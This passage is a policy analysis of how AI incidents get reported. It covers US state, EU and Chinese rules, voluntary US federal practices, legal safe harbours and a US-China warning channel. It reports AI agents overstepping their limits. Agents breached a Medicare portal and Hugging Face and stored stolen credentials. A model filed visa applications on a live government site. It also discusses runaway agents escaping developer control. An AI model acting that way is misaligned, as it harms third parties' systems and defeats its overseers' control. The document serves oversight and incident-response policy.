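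The choice of starting point would not have mattered under either American law, because nobody died or suffered bodily injury in the Medicare breach and there is no sign that it met the deception test. New York's law wasn't in force anyway. The EU code is the most likely to cover the breach, since its category of serious cybersecurity breaches includes cyberattacks. OpenAI could argue that access to a statistics portal wasn't serious enough, or that an incident in Australia did not concern the EU. China's rules would not have applied to a portal in Australia. A similar Australian rule would have placed the duty on the portal's operator, which seems not to have noticed the intrusion.

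Even if the rules had covered the incident, Australia could have been left waiting for a warning. California could have passed a report to the US government, but its law doesn't mention foreign governments. New York's phrase "other governmental entities" might be broad enough to include them. The EU can share confidential information with foreign regulators, but only under suitable confidentiality arrangements. None of the three sets of rules requires the developer to warn the owner of the affected system directly, which would have helped Australia most.

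### The American practices of October 2026

The ten voluntary practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published on 16 October recommend a direct warning. The last three cover telling affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information with the public.

Developers should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including third parties that weren't its final target, according to the National Law Review. In July this would have covered both Hugging Face and the outside company where OpenAI's agents stored stolen credentials. Developers should also give the victims' responders timelines and transcripts. The laws don't require developers to do either.

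A developer should first meet its legal duties to notify government, including any that apply to cybersecurity incidents. It should then voluntarily send details of the agents' behaviour to two federal centres, one at NIST and the other at the NSA, concentrating on what the agents did without permission and why. Developers can also report near-misses through this channel, which OpenAI's staff could have used in May or June, before the Hugging Face break-in.

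The practice on public sharing is the weakest of the three. According to the National Law Review's summary, developers should inform the public when and where the law requires it, but no law requires this for most control incidents.

Several of the earlier practices would improve the reports. Developers should keep tamper-resistant logs, have people check the key facts, and cross-check those facts with models from outside the agent's family. The investigators at OpenAI, by contrast, had to rely on a model that had taken part in the attack. Developers should also set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents to them.

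Both federal recipients have drawbacks. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) describes the NIST centre, the former CAISI, as having no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre has also stopped publishing its research. Two unnamed former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political interference, though others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more money. The NSA has far greater resources, but it breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting American ones. It could use a report of an unpatched flaw for either purpose, so a developer with foreign customers may hesitate to submit one.

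New York's law could make federal guidance binding. The state office may designate a federal guidance document as an alternative to its own reporting rules if the document is at least as strict. A developer that chose this route would break state law by failing to follow the guidance. But the October practices appear to set no deadline in hours or days, so they probably aren't strict enough to qualify.

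### What the White House and Singapore asked for

No federal law requires AI developers to report safety incidents to the government, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* (2026), a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo. Proposed laws have stalled in Congress. The voluntary accord that leading developers signed with the White House in September commits them to finding and fixing safety problems, but it doesn't require them to notify regulators and sets no reporting deadline.

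After Anthropic disclosed that its model had filed visa applications on a live government website, the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to disclose such incidents immediately and repair any harm. Its leaders warned that "delayed notification" would not be tolerated (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Because Anthropic had reported the visa applications itself, other companies may have concluded that reporting an incident leads to a public scolding, though a company that stayed silent and was later found out would presumably fare worse.

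On 15 October the White House's AI task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a reporting system meant to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports that the task force adopted its charter that day, which started a 120-day period for its work, ending on 12 February 2027. Stan adds that the meeting didn't discuss new laws or rules.

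Two days later the task force's head, Jay Clayton, called incident reporting a central priority. He cited the visa applications as a reason to consider making reports mandatory, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The task force isn't a regulator, so Congress or an agency with the necessary powers would have to impose any binding duty to report.

On 3 December officials met the companies that had signed the accord. The companies' commitments, listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), don't include a reporting system. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. Each must also announce how it will check that its models don't access computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for these controls are due a month later.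 Such monitoring may shorten disclosure delays more than a reporting deadline would, because late detection accounted for most of the delay in the Philadelphia and Hugging Face cases.

On 13 October K. Shanmugam, Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, said that Singapore and other countries had asked the major AI companies to share details of incidents immediately, so that governments could follow events in real time. Two days later, OpenAI promised to alert affected organisations in Singapore as soon as it was confident that an incident had occurred. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, would not commit to a deadline in hours or days and said the company was waiting to see whether Singapore would set one, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*.

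Lehane defended the condition by saying that some governments want a deep analysis before they hear from OpenAI, while others want to know at once. His point is fair, but developers don't need one compromise for all governments. They can send a short warning marked as unconfirmed and let each government decide whether to act or wait. False alarms would be a burden, particularly for small countries with few specialists. In OpenAI's review of 50 petabytes of data, AI flagged material for people to examine, and many of the flags may have been mistakes. "Reasonable belief", the test in New York's law, is a better threshold for reporting than either the first automatic flag or full confidence.

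OpenAI also lets affected organisations decide whether it names them publicly. This protects victims from embarrassment and probably makes them more willing to cooperate, but it limits what outsiders can check, since they may learn only that an agent entered an unnamed system.

### When a full report is evidence in court

Plaintiffs can use a developer's candid report against it. California and New York exempt these reports from public-records requests, so a journalist can't get them from the state that way, but the exemptions don't expressly stop a plaintiff from demanding them in a lawsuit. Neither law limits the use of reports as evidence. New York's office must also consider sending them to the state attorney general, who enforces the act.

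The attorneys general can seek penalties for failing to report an incident, but not merely for having one. But they can also penalise a large developer for breaking its own published safety framework, and a frank account of what went wrong might prove that it did.

The voluntary practices create a sharper conflict with legal privilege, which can protect lawyers' communications and some investigations from disclosure in court. The National Law Review notes that the practices don't address privilege, and advises companies to conduct investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate. But the practices recommend giving timelines and transcripts to affected parties, who are the most likely to sue. Giving them a privileged analysis could end its protection. A cautious lawyer would therefore tell the company to share raw facts but withhold its explanation of the causes, which other developers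 need to avoid the same mistake.

Liability can also encourage developers to behave well. The National Law Review expects the voluntary practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. A developer that failed to warn a victim might then have to explain to a court why it ignored the government's advice. Clayton was similarly strict about AI products that hack websites, saying, "If your product does that, you are responsible."

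GovAI proposes testing safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports. A safe harbour could waive penalties or restrict what courts and regulators may do with a report. A 2022 US law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure is a model for such restrictions. Plaintiffs can't use a company's required incident report as evidence or obtain documents that the company created solely to prepare it, but they can still obtain the company's ordinary records. Similarly, in American air-crash investigations, the safety board's conclusions are inadmissible in suits for damages, but most of the underlying facts remain available. Anonymous reporting is another option, but a weak one because there are so few frontier developers.

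One objection is that such protection shields wrongdoing. A company could ignore warnings, let its agents damage other people's systems and then put the worst facts into a protected report. Victims would struggle to prove negligence, and the company would have less reason to prevent the next incident.

The seriousness of this objection depends on what the law protects. Suppose a developer's report admits that staff saw an alert in June and let a dangerous test continue. If the law protected every fact in the report, the victim would lose important evidence. Under the 2022 model, the victim could still obtain the original alert and the staff's messages from June, and would lose only the company's later account of them. That loss seems acceptable in exchange for a faster and franker warning. The protection should lapse if the company lies, misses the deadline or caused the harm deliberately.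 It should also apply only if the victim is told about the incident, since people can't demand records of an incident they have never heard of.

A safe harbour may not change much by itself. Legal protection persuaded few companies to contribute to the Department of Homeland Security's exchange of cyber threat information. A safe harbour would probably work best alongside a duty to report, so that a company that failed to report would risk both a penalty and the loss of its protection.

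GovAI proposes extending mandatory reporting to near-misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also proposes requiring independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases and specifying which data developers must preserve. A safe harbour makes most sense for near-misses, because nobody has yet been harmed and there is little wrongdoing to shield. Regulators would need to set a threshold for reporting, since agents that often search for weaknesses could otherwise generate thousands of reports a week.

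### The channel between the United States and China

In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to create a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Delo, in a commentary written before further talks due in November, calls this the most concrete result of the meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. It argues that both governments first have to solve the problem that their own leading companies don't give them the information the channel would carry.

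The Medicare breach illustrates the problem on the American side. If the portal had been Chinese, OpenAI would have known about the breach in August, but no federal law would have required it to tell the US government. American officials could have used the channel throughout that month without knowing there was a breach to report.

China's government has more power over its companies but has divided AI oversight among several agencies. Delo reports that some lack technical expertise, while many of the best specialists work at private institutes that can't compel a developer to open its models or logs. The government has sent officials to Chinese laboratories to discuss limiting the release of the most advanced models, so it can clearly get developers to listen. But to learn about an escaped agent within hours, it would need a permanent team that could interpret what the developer told it.

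Each government would also worry about revealing what its developers' unreleased models can do, but it could send a useful warning without describing the model. It could say that an agent from its territory had been active on the other country's networks since a certain date, list the internet addresses the agent was using, and say whether the developer had stopped it. The recipient could block those addresses without knowing the model's name, how the developer had trained it or what else it could do. If the agent was already attacking the recipient's systems, the warning would reveal little that the recipient couldn't learn from its own logs.

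The treaty on early warning of nuclear accidents, which governments agreed on after the Chernobyl disaster, works in a similar way. A country must report when and where an accident happened and describe the radioactive release that might cross a border. Neighbouring countries can use that information to protect people without needing the reactor's blueprints.

The technique an agent used is much harder to share. If the technique exploited an unpatched flaw in widely used software, the recipient could use the details to fix its own systems or to attack other people's. Sending them privately to a Chinese software maker wouldn't avoid this risk, because Chinese rules require such companies to report flaws in their products to the government within two days. An American developer could wait until a patch was ready and send it with the warning. If the attack was still going on, the developer could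 recommend disconnecting the affected product without explaining the flaw, though a skilled engineer would then know which product to search for it.

Officials could also use the channel to ask questions. If Chinese officials found an autonomous agent on a power company's network, they could ask whether any American developer had lost control of one. If the American side quickly confirmed this and said the agent was being shut down, that could stop Chinese officials from treating an accident as an attack by the US government. A denial would be less useful, because the Chinese side couldn't verify it and the American side might not know that a developer had lost control. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use their nuclear communications link for questions about cyber incidents, which gave them a reliable way to ask but didn't oblige either side to believe the answer.

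A government could abuse the channel by blaming its own deliberate hacking on a runaway agent, or by inventing an incident to get its rival to pause a model. The recipient could check some claims by looking for the reported addresses in its own logs and seeing whether the activity stopped when the sender said it had. A few accurate warnings about minor incidents would probably build more trust than a detailed agreement about catastrophes, and would also show whether each government can get a prompt answer from its own developers.
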